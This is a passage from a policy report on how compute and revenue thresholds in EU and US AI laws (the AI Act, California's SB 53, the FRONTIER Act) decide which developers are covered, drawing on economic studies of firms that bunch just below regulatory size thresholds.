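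A service loses its status under the DSA if its average number of users stays below 45 million for a full year. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts ChatGPT search at about 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026, so it would have to lose more than three quarters of them to fall below that threshold.

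## Which companies and models the thresholds cover

No law requires OpenAI to tell the public how much computation went into a model, although EU law requires it to publish user numbers for ChatGPT search. Most leading developers keep their computation figures secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that they also increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two inputs to the simplest formula for training compute. Regulators can ask for the numbers, but everyone else relies on outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a public database of AI models.

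### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI estimates training compute from whatever a developer has disclosed. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to use the parameter formula. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate on the number of chips and the length of the training run, and its Mistral Large estimate on a known training cost and the rates of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. Some disclosures are too vague for a precise estimate. Anthropic indicated only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations, nearly the whole range between the European and American thresholds.

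If there are no such clues, the institute estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests. To check the method, the researchers hid the known compute of several models and tried to predict it. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

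The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on how long they work on each question. Epoch AI gives no figure for these models. It judges only that they passed 10^25, based on the developer's supply of chips and the model each was probably built on.

A developer's own estimate of training compute also depends on assumptions. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on two models whose developer checked them against the EU AI Act, puts the larger one at about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. That total is based on measurements of how hard the chips worked, and is 2.2 times what the developer would have got by assuming they ran at 30 percent of top speed. The choice made no legal difference in this case, because even running every chip at full speed throughout would have given a total of 7.1 × 10^23, far below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

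### The count so far

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training at the time. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. The list counts a base model once, however many variants developers have made from it.

The 33 models came from only 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Z.ai had two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco had one each. Seven of the 12 developers are American and three are Chinese.

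Only two models on the list were above 10^26. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. The other was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but that estimate is marked speculative because the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, though a typical error in the test-score method would be enough to raise that to 1.4 × 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts put recent models from OpenAI and xAI above the threshold, so analysts agreed about xAI but differed on whether the other company was Anthropic or OpenAI.

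Brookings's explanation of SB 53 says that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. It also says that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These statements conflict, because a large frontier developer must be a frontier developer, which requires meeting the compute threshold. The list of companies is plausible. The statement about compute was already wrong when California passed the law, since Grok-3, which exceeds the threshold, had been out for seven months.

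There seems to be no comparable public count for late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have almost certainly used more compute since Grok 4 without disclosing it. David Sacks said in November that 10^25 was about 100 times below the leading models, which would put them near 10^27.

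OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to train a model with 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. A tenth of that computing power, running at 40 percent of top speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chips for a 10^26 run at $70 million, less than 1 percent of that spending.

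Newer models don't always use more pre-training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. This doesn't show whether GPT-5 exceeds the threshold in California's SB 53, because the law also counts compute from later training, and reasoning models get a lot of that training.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

In 2025, two groups tried to predict how many models would pass the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing power available for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in past training compute and a more cautious analyst's figure of 3.4-fold. They also assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

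Next they divided this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold increase in model size went with roughly eight to 13 times as much total compute. The largest model could take 5 to 50 percent of a year's training compute. This share reflects how concentrated the industry is. At 50 percent, at most two developers can train a model of the largest size that year, while at 5 percent up to 20 can.

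Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then estimated how much compute other models would use by assuming that the historical distribution below the largest run would continue. Its median scenario includes a $200 billion training cluster by 2030. The researchers lowered their original investment figures after finding that spending at that level would require an unreasonable amount of electricity.

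| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 (90 percent interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 (90 percent interval) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 (low and high scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 (low and high scenarios) |

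If the number in the median scenario grew steadily between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028. That is well above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their range. This agreement is less reassuring because both groups used the same database of "notable" models. A model can qualify for the database by being widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best of its kind. Smaller models often meet none of these criteria, so both forecasts probably undercount models far below the frontier.

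When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. Epoch AI's median scenario implies that nearly 30 should have passed 10^26 by now. Public estimates put three models above that level: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Secrecy probably explains most of the gap, but the forecasts may also have been somewhat high, since Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The true number is almost certainly well above three and could easily be below 30.

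None of these figures is the number of regulated companies. The 2025 list had 2.75 models per developer, and at that ratio 165 models would come from 60 developers. Sixty is probably too high, because the same few laboratories release several large models a year. Kumar and Manning also point out that neither European nor American rules would apply to a model offered only in China, for example, while companies that modify other developers' models could add to the total.

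The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon capture a couple of hundred. This criticism is fair for the compute threshold alone but much weaker for the American laws as a whole, because a developer above 10^26 has only light duties until it also passes the revenue test. The number of companies that have both a frontier model and sales above $500 million will grow far more slowly than the number of models.

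### Who has published a framework since SB 53

California does not seem to keep a public list of large frontier developers, so the best evidence of which companies consider themselves covered is the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, from Microsoft to smaller firms such as Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Most of these policies were voluntary and predated SB 53, so publication alone doesn't show that a company is covered.

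The dates are more useful. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks up to September 2026. Eight of the companies are American firms that might be large frontier developers:

| Company | Most recent document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 | July 2026 (first version December 2025) |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 2026 (first version December 2025) |
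| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 |

Anthropic's document has the clearest link to the California law. In it, the company promises a justification within 30 days of any material change, a commitment Zhu describes as following the law almost word for word. The evidence for xAI is timing, since it issued its newly titled framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. Microsoft's list of changes mentions "regulatory obligations", but these could be European. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) links the updates by Anthropic,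 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in both the United States and the EU.

About six companies have behaved as if they were covered, which fits Brookings's estimate of five to eight. It is harder to tell whether Amazon and Nvidia are covered. Both have enormous revenue and could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. They may not have done such a run, or they may think their 2025 documents are good enough.

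xAI also shows what affiliate aggregation does. In 2025 it merged with the social network X, whose advertising sales alone are far above $500 million a year. Whatever xAI earned from its models, it could not have stayed below California's revenue threshold after that.

The best-known dispute under SB 53 is about whether OpenAI complied with the law, not whether the law covers it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

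A company can also try to narrow which models its framework covers. Zhu found that Meta replaced its February 2025 framework in late March without changing the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the frontier, but the replacement covered only those that exceeded it. SB 53 makes this harder, because a large developer's framework must apply to its models trained with more than 10^26 operations, however the company defines the frontier.

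### Six companies under four tests

The table below applies the heavier tier of SB 53, both upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act and the test in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) to six organisations. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, is a laboratory that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. It had reportedly raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, and its sales are assumed to be still near zero. All the compute figures are outside estimates.

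| Company | Largest training run with a public estimate | SB 53, heavier duties | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 5 × 10^25 | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Very probably | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | None | No | No | No | Yes, if it has trained a model above 10^25 and spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
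| DeepSeek | 3 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Only if it passes one of the money tests |
| Saudi Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | No, but a single run above 10^26 would change that | No | No | Only if it passes one of the money tests |

Alphabet's row is based on inference. Its highest figure on the 2025 list is for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, and the list has no figures for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro. But given Google's supply of chips, it has surely passed 10^26 since then, and Alphabet's revenue and AI spending are many times what any of the tests requires.

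Anthropic's spending is the uncertain part. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, growing fourfold a year, which would add up to about $36 billion for 2024 to 2026. Much of that was spent running finished models for customers, which the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention. Anthropic would meet the $10 billion threshold if it spent a little over a quarter of the total on development.

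Whether the American tests cover Mistral and DeepSeek depends only on compute, so the companies' missing financial figures don't matter there. Mistral's largest training run with a compute estimate would have to be about five times bigger to reach 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek's more than 30 times bigger. Either company may have trained a larger model since. Under Anthropic's framework, Mistral is above the compute threshold, so whether it is covered depends on the financial tests, but its research spending is not public.

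Saudi Aramco is unusual in the group because nearly all of its yearly revenue of more than $400 billion comes from oil and gas. It has one AI model barely above 10^25. If it trained even one model above 10^26, its oil sales would immediately make it a large frontier developer in California, leaving aside whether the state could enforce that against a Saudi company. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it unless it also passed the spending test. Anthropic's framework doesn't count oil revenue, and would cover Aramco only if its AI business or AI research became large in its own right.

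### "And" or "or"

The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers cover only companies that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, while Anthropic's framework requires meeting only one of the two.

Suppose Safe Superintelligence trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $1.2 billion on research in a year and earns nothing. It would have only the lighter duties under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue, however much they spend. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully.

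If the laboratory starts selling access to the model for $5 million a month, it passes the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold in the eleventh month. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a company's totals are recalculated on the first day of every month, and a new large developer has 90 days to publish its framework once the law's first year is over. At $60 million a year, the laboratory would still be far below California's $500 million threshold. If it earned $3 billion in 2027, California's heavier duties would begin only in January 2028, because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. That is a long delay, since a laboratory can release several generations of models in a year.

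The spending tests also measure different periods. A laboratory that spends $500 million a year for three years meets the FRONTIER Act's test for large developers, which uses a three-year total, but not Anthropic's, which uses one year. So Anthropic's "or" covers a laboratory without revenue only if it spends very heavily in a single year.

Changing "and" to "or" between the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests would be a mistake, because any frontier developer with more than $50 million in sales over three years would then count as large, whatever it sold. Aramco or a supermarket chain would qualify after one big training run. "Or" works in Anthropic's version because its revenue test counts only revenue from AI. If Congress wanted to cover rich laboratories with no sales, the simplest fix would be to drop the revenue test and keep the spending test.

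### Capable models below the thresholds and weaker ones above

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented model that the thresholds don't cover. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts its training compute at about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's. When DeepSeek released it in December 2024, it outperformed other open-weight models (those anyone can download) on many tests. These models included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 12 times as much compute to train. The EU's threshold therefore puts Llama 3.1 405B in the heavily regulated class but leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, unless the Commission designates it.

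The Carnegie Endowment says American government testers found it far easier to hijack DeepSeek's models, or to get around their safety rules, than to do the same with similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is good evidence of weak safeguards, but the harm a poorly safeguarded model can do is limited by its capabilities, and DeepSeek's models were not the most capable.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, another Chinese open-weight model, is in a similar position. It has about 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^24 training operations. Epoch AI gives it a capability score of 140.4, almost the same as the 140.5 of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. California requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework, but Moonshot has no such duty unless it has trained another model with much more compute.

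These gaps matter more when efficient models come close to the leading ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, matched the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. If Z.ai trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, as it seems to have done with its earlier models, none of the American laws covers it.

Covered companies also release models below the thresholds. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 still imposes duties on OpenAI as a company, but it requires a report before release only for frontier models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

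Over-inclusion is mostly a problem at the 10^25 threshold. Inflection-2, from 2023, is exactly on the threshold, and Aramco's Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra are just above it. None is near the frontier today, but each would be presumed to have systemic risk if its developer offered it in the EU. Three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, are probably above 10^25 as well. They can produce convincing fakes but can't help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers could try to rebut the presumption, so the burden may be small.

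It is hard to find a model above 10^26 operations of training compute that clearly shouldn't be covered. The few models above that level with public compute estimates all came from leading laboratories and were among the strongest of their time. The higher threshold more often misses models that should be covered, and the revenue test adds to this problem by giving lighter duties to low-revenue laboratories like Safe Superintelligence.

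Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, four had published no safety framework: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of the four has a model with a public training compute estimate above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The other five had all published frameworks before the law required one. SB 53 made their voluntary commitments legally binding, which has some value, but it has so far had little effect on the four companies without frameworks.

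Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, along with many harmless models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Adding a financial threshold could exempt most developers of the harmless models, but it might also exempt DeepSeek. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it did, because DeepSeek publishes no financial accounts.

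## Economic models and statistical studies of firms near a threshold

A revenue test like California's saves small developers money but subjects their models to lighter rules or none. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly in tax, labour law and banking, and have measured how companies respond when a rule begins to apply at a known size. Much of the theory favours exempting small firms, but it usually assumes that a small firm can do only a little harm, which may not be true for AI.

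### The case for exempting small firms

Because many compliance costs are fixed, regulating a tiny firm costs nearly as much as regulating a big one, and it prevents far less harm if harm grows with sales. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that when compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, replacing uniform rules with lighter ones for small firms can make some people better off and nobody worse off. Bradford (2004) modelled how costs and benefits change with firm size and concluded that the model supported small-business exemptions whatever its assumptions, but was less sure after considering practical matters such as transaction costs and the combined effect of many regulations.

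Value-added tax (VAT) is the simplest example, because businesses usually have to register for it only when their sales pass a threshold. *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax* (Keen and Mintz, 2004) derives a rule for choosing that threshold when firms' sizes are fixed, by weighing the tax collected against the cost of collecting it.

Suppose taxing a small shop costs the tax office $100 a year and costs the shop $500 a year in record-keeping. The tax is 15 percent of value added, and value added is 40 percent of sales, so each dollar of sales brings in 6 cents. Suppose a dollar of public money is worth $1.20 to society, because raising it through other taxes does some damage. Moving 6 cents from the shop to the treasury then gains society 1.2 cents. The costs come to $620, since the tax office's $100 is public money and counts as $120. Dividing $620 by 1.2 cents gives a threshold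 of about $52,000 in sales.

According to Satterthwaite's *On the Threshold*, economists who study VAT broadly agree that high thresholds are more efficient than low ones, yet countries tend to set low ones.

The VAT calculation ignores the fact that some firms will hold down their sales to stay exempt. Keen and Mintz's second model allows for this. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, found that it can still be best to exempt a sizeable number of firms, even though some medium-sized ones then shrink to the cut-off and leave a gap in the range of firm sizes. A gap above a threshold therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is in the wrong place. Dharmapala and colleagues also cite Japan, which introduced a VAT in 1989 with favourable treatment for firms selling less than 500 million yen a year. Firms then clustered just below that figure.

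Wrongly exempting a small shop with $30,000 in sales costs the treasury only the $1,800 in tax the shop would have paid, whereas the harm from an exempt AI developer's mistakes has no such limit.

### Kaplow's result and its limits

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) showed that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher exemption threshold, contrary to the usual argument. In Kaplow's model, each unit of output harms other people, and a regulated firm does less harm per unit than an exempt one. Compliance costs a firm a fixed amount plus an amount for each unit it makes. The regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is. Brock and Evans had assumed that the government could see each firm's type, and Kaplow points out that this makes the problem very different.

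The best exemption in this model can be zero, no matter how much compliance costs. Suppose a firm with $10 million in sales and $2 million in profit can't afford a $5 million duty, so it closes without an exemption. Society loses only the $2 million in profit, because customers in the model pay exactly what the product is worth to them and so lose nothing when the firm closes. If the firm would have done $3 million of harm a year, society is $1 million better off with it closed. The result is the same if the duty costs $50 million, because the firm still closes instead of paying.

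If the harm is $1 million a year, the same calculation favours an exemption. A small exemption also encourages some barely profitable regulated firms to shrink, which reduces the harm they do. In this model, whether an exemption is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how much harm unregulated firms do, and can't be judged from compliance costs alone.

Kaplow also found that a threshold can be useful even if no firm crosses it. The largest firms hold their output down to stay exempt, and if that output is harmful, the reduction is a benefit. Similarly, a compute threshold that persuaded every AI developer to train smaller models could reduce risk even if no developer filed a report. That would work only if developers couldn't get the same dangerous abilities another way, but DeepSeek-V3 outperformed models trained with many times more compute.

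The economic model does not hold when a small firm can do great harm, because it assumes that harm depends on output. A laboratory with no sales might train an AI model that helps somebody carry out an attack, and that danger is not proportional to the laboratory's revenue. The usual argument for exempting small firms fails in this case too, because it makes the same assumption.

A duty costing $5 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by half a percentage point. For a $100 billion incident, a reduction of 1 in 20,000 is enough. Neither calculation depends on the developer's revenue, though a firm with very little money might have to close because of the cost. Revenue gives a rough idea of how many people use a model, and so how many might misuse it, but it indicates very little about the worst harm one of them could do.

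Small firms are also harder to deter through the courts. A company with $10 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Kaplow notes that this is a standard argument for regulating firms in advance, yet legislatures often exempt the firms it fits best. He cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries where firms could be sued. He also cites U.S. evidence that production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this made the air dirtier.

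### A firm deciding whether to cross

Suppose a duty costs $5 million a year and begins when a firm's yearly revenue passes $500 million. Profit before the duty is 20 percent of revenue. A firm that stops growing at $500 million in revenue makes $100 million in profit.

| Revenue if the firm keeps growing | Profit after paying for the duty | Profit if it stops at $500 million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
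| $510 million | $97 million | $100 million | Stop |
| $520 million | $99 million | $100 million | Stop |
| $525 million | $100 million | $100 million | No difference |
| $550 million | $105 million | $100 million | Cross |
| $1.5 billion | $295 million | $100 million | Cross |

Firms that would otherwise have sales of between $500 million and $525 million do better by stopping at the threshold. The band is wider when extra sales are less profitable, and would reach $600 million if each extra dollar of sales brought in only 5 cents of profit.

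How long a firm would spend in the band depends on its growth. A firm growing 5 percent a year takes a year to get from $500 million to $525 million in revenue, and might well decide to wait. A firm that triples its revenue every year gets through in about 16 days. Staying exempt to save $5 million makes little sense for that firm, because it would have to give up most of the following year's growth, when it could have earned $295 million after paying for the duty.

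Delaying a sale by a few weeks is much cheaper for a firm than giving up growth. Under SB 53's calendar-year test, a firm on course for $503 million in annual revenue could try to push $4 million of sales from December into January and put off the heavier duties for a year. Accounting rules limit this but don't rule it out. Delaying sales would gain a firm much less under the FRONTIER Act's rolling three-year totals.

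The example also helps explain why compliance costs drop out of the social calculation in Kaplow's model for a firm that is indifferent between staying below the threshold and crossing it. A firm that would have earned $525 million gives up $5 million in profit by stopping and avoids $5 million in compliance costs. These cancel, so the net effect on society is the change in harm. The firm sells about 5 percent less, but each sale is now unregulated. If harm is proportional to sales, total harm falls only if the duty would have cut harm per sale by less than about 5 percent. Any reasonably effective duty would cut it by more, so society is worse off when the firm stops.

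A duty costing $50 million would stretch the band to $750 million. The undecided firm would then reduce total harm by stopping at the threshold if the duty cut harm per sale by less than a third. So firms that shrink to avoid a rule do the least damage when the rule is expensive and weak, and they may even reduce total harm.

### How economists measure bunching

When nobody knows what a duty costs, economists can reverse this example and estimate the cost from the number of firms on each side of the threshold. Suppose a country has about 20 firms in every $5 million band of revenue around $500 million. After the duty begins, there are 120 firms in the band just below the threshold and none in the five bands above it. The 100 extra firms below match the 100 missing above, so the largest firm that kept its revenue under the threshold would otherwise have had revenue of about $525 million. If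 20 percent of revenue is profit, that firm gave up about $5 million in profit, so it presumably expected the duty to cost about that much.

In real data, some firms still sit just above the threshold because they couldn't adjust in time or expected to grow. Researchers also have to estimate how many firms there would have been at each size without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to firms further from the threshold or by looking at the years before the rule began. They then check whether the same method finds bunching at other round numbers, where no rule starts.

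Bunching is easiest to see when a firm bears the whole cost as soon as it crosses the threshold. Under most income taxes, someone who earns a dollar over the top of a tax band pays the higher rate only on that dollar. The heavier duties in AI laws, by contrast, apply in full at the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, a report on bank thresholds, calls such distortions "cliff" effects, but it also says a single size test is objective and transparent.

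The method captures costs that companies find hard to list, such as managers' time. It does not measure a rule's benefits, and its estimates can be badly wrong if firms lie about their size.

### French firms with 49 employees

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council (elected staff representatives) with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. They also face tougher rules on collective dismissals. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect of this threshold using tax records on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers.

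In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In French tax records, the number spikes at 49 employees, drops sharply at 50, and is lower than expected at larger sizes. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive, as one would expect if some could have grown but chose not to.

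Garicano and colleagues used the shape of this break to estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of France's GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. In their model, the duties reduce large firms' demand for workers, and some people lose their jobs because French wages don't fall enough to compensate. Small firms gain because they pay somewhat lower wages and are exempt from the duties.

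These estimates depend a good deal on the model. The 2.3 percent becomes 0.7 or 5.9 percent under other assumptions about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow. The model also produced a negative fixed cost, meaning that firms gain nearly one worker's yearly wage by crossing the threshold. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the record-keeping may help firms run better. That is possible, but the gain looks a bit like an artifact of fitting the model to the data.

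The more serious problem is that employers reported those headcounts themselves. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated each firm's headcount from social security records, which list every employee and are much harder to fake, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

Askenazy and colleagues then compared the two figures firm by firm. Many firms of every size reported too few employees, but the share rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold. Firms that actually had 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, so that they reported 49. Those with 51 tended to leave out two and those with 52 left out three, and the pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Careless counting would not produce this pattern. It would also lead some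 firms with 48 employees to report 49, but the researchers found no matching spike in over-reporting.

Firms could get away with under-reporting their headcount because the figure on the tax form didn't affect their tax, so inspectors had no reason to check it. It was also often the only figure that a trade union could look up. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a shorter version of the research by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), reports that the share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49. The share didn't jump when the recalculated headcount passed 49, although the law depended on a measure much closer to the recalculated headcount.

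Garicano and colleagues also reported similar results from social security data. They argued that most of their estimated cost came from there being fewer firms at all sizes above 50, so it didn't depend on the spike. But Askenazy and colleagues found that this permanent drop appears in the tax records and not in their own recalculated figures. Their evidence is more convincing, mainly because it shows firms leaving out exactly as many people as they needed to stay below 50. French firms wanted to avoid the duties, but many seem to have done so on paper while continuing to grow, and the real economic loss is probably well below 3.4 percent of GDP.

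The AI laws have the same weakness that made this possible, because they rely on developers' own compute figures. If developers near 10^26 operations ever start avoiding the threshold, they could do so much more easily by choosing favorably which training runs to count than by training a smaller model.

### American banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

Bank assets are harder to misstate than a headcount on a tax form because supervisors examine them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put new requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones on those above $50 billion. Banks above $50 billion faced annual stress tests, tighter capital and liquidity rules, and a duty to write "living wills" (plans for winding the bank up if it fails), according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

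*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found more banks than expected just below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. It found no such excess before the Act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rule began. It estimated from the size of the excess that the $10 billion rules cost banks the equivalent of 0.41 percent of yearly profits, and the $50 billion rules another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is about $4.2 million a year, roughly the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

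The banks' own estimates were usually much larger. Alvero and colleagues think the banks may have inflated them to win lighter rules, and legislators had little other evidence. The researchers' figure is also a model's estimate, but it is based on what banks gave up to avoid the rules, and a bank would have lost money by exaggerating that way.

Some of the adjustment seems to have been real. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks. Businesses that borrow from these banks may therefore bear some of the cost, although Alvero and colleagues estimated this wider cost at only 0.02 percent of the output of bank-dependent firms.

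Siedlarek and Wang's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* covers 2016 to 2023, when regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with several higher ones. Fewer banks then stayed just below $50 billion, and banks began bunching below $100 billion and $250 billion. The timing is good evidence that the rules caused the bunching. But several banks grew past their next threshold, presumably because growth was worth more to them than staying exempt.

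### Listed companies and the $75 million line

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their own financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. Regulators first applied these requirements to companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million, and repeatedly postponed them for smaller ones. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smaller companies from the auditor's check.

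The measure, called public float, leaves out shares that insiders hold. A company can reduce it by shrinking its business, by moving shares from outsiders to insiders, or by letting its share price fall. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs of all three. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares in outsiders' hands than similar companies that had no reason to stay below the line. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings.

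Companies responded to the $75 million threshold both by cutting investment and by announcing bad news at convenient moments. Cutting investment shrinks a company, and the economy loses whatever the money would have built, but a well-timed announcement may do almost no economic harm, and the news may even be true. The number of companies below the threshold therefore doesn't measure how much output was lost.

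The exemption also hurt investors. Kaplow cites a 2013 study by Holder, Karim and Robin indicating that exempt companies' financial reporting got worse relative to that of moderately larger companies. Studies of bunching can measure what a rule costs the firms that avoid it, but they can't show what harm the rule would have prevented.

### Mergers that no longer had to be reported

Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) comes closer to measuring what a rule prevents. American companies have to notify the government before large mergers, which gives officials time to block a deal that would harm competition. In early 2001 the main size threshold for reporting rose from $15 million to $50 million. Mergers below the new threshold were still illegal if they harmed competition, but officials no longer received advance notice of them.

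Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Among the exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between direct competitors rose sharply. The larger deals serve as a control, because a general boom in mergers would have shown up among them too. The most likely explanation is that the old reporting duty had deterred companies from buying their competitors.

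Wollmann's comparison shows that an exemption can change what firms do as well as what they file. It doesn't measure the damage from those mergers, some of which may have been harmless or even useful. The AI laws also rely heavily on reporting. If a developer has been careful partly because it must publish a safety framework, raising the threshold above its size might lead it to take more risks, and the public would be less likely to find out.

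### Whether large firms want the rules

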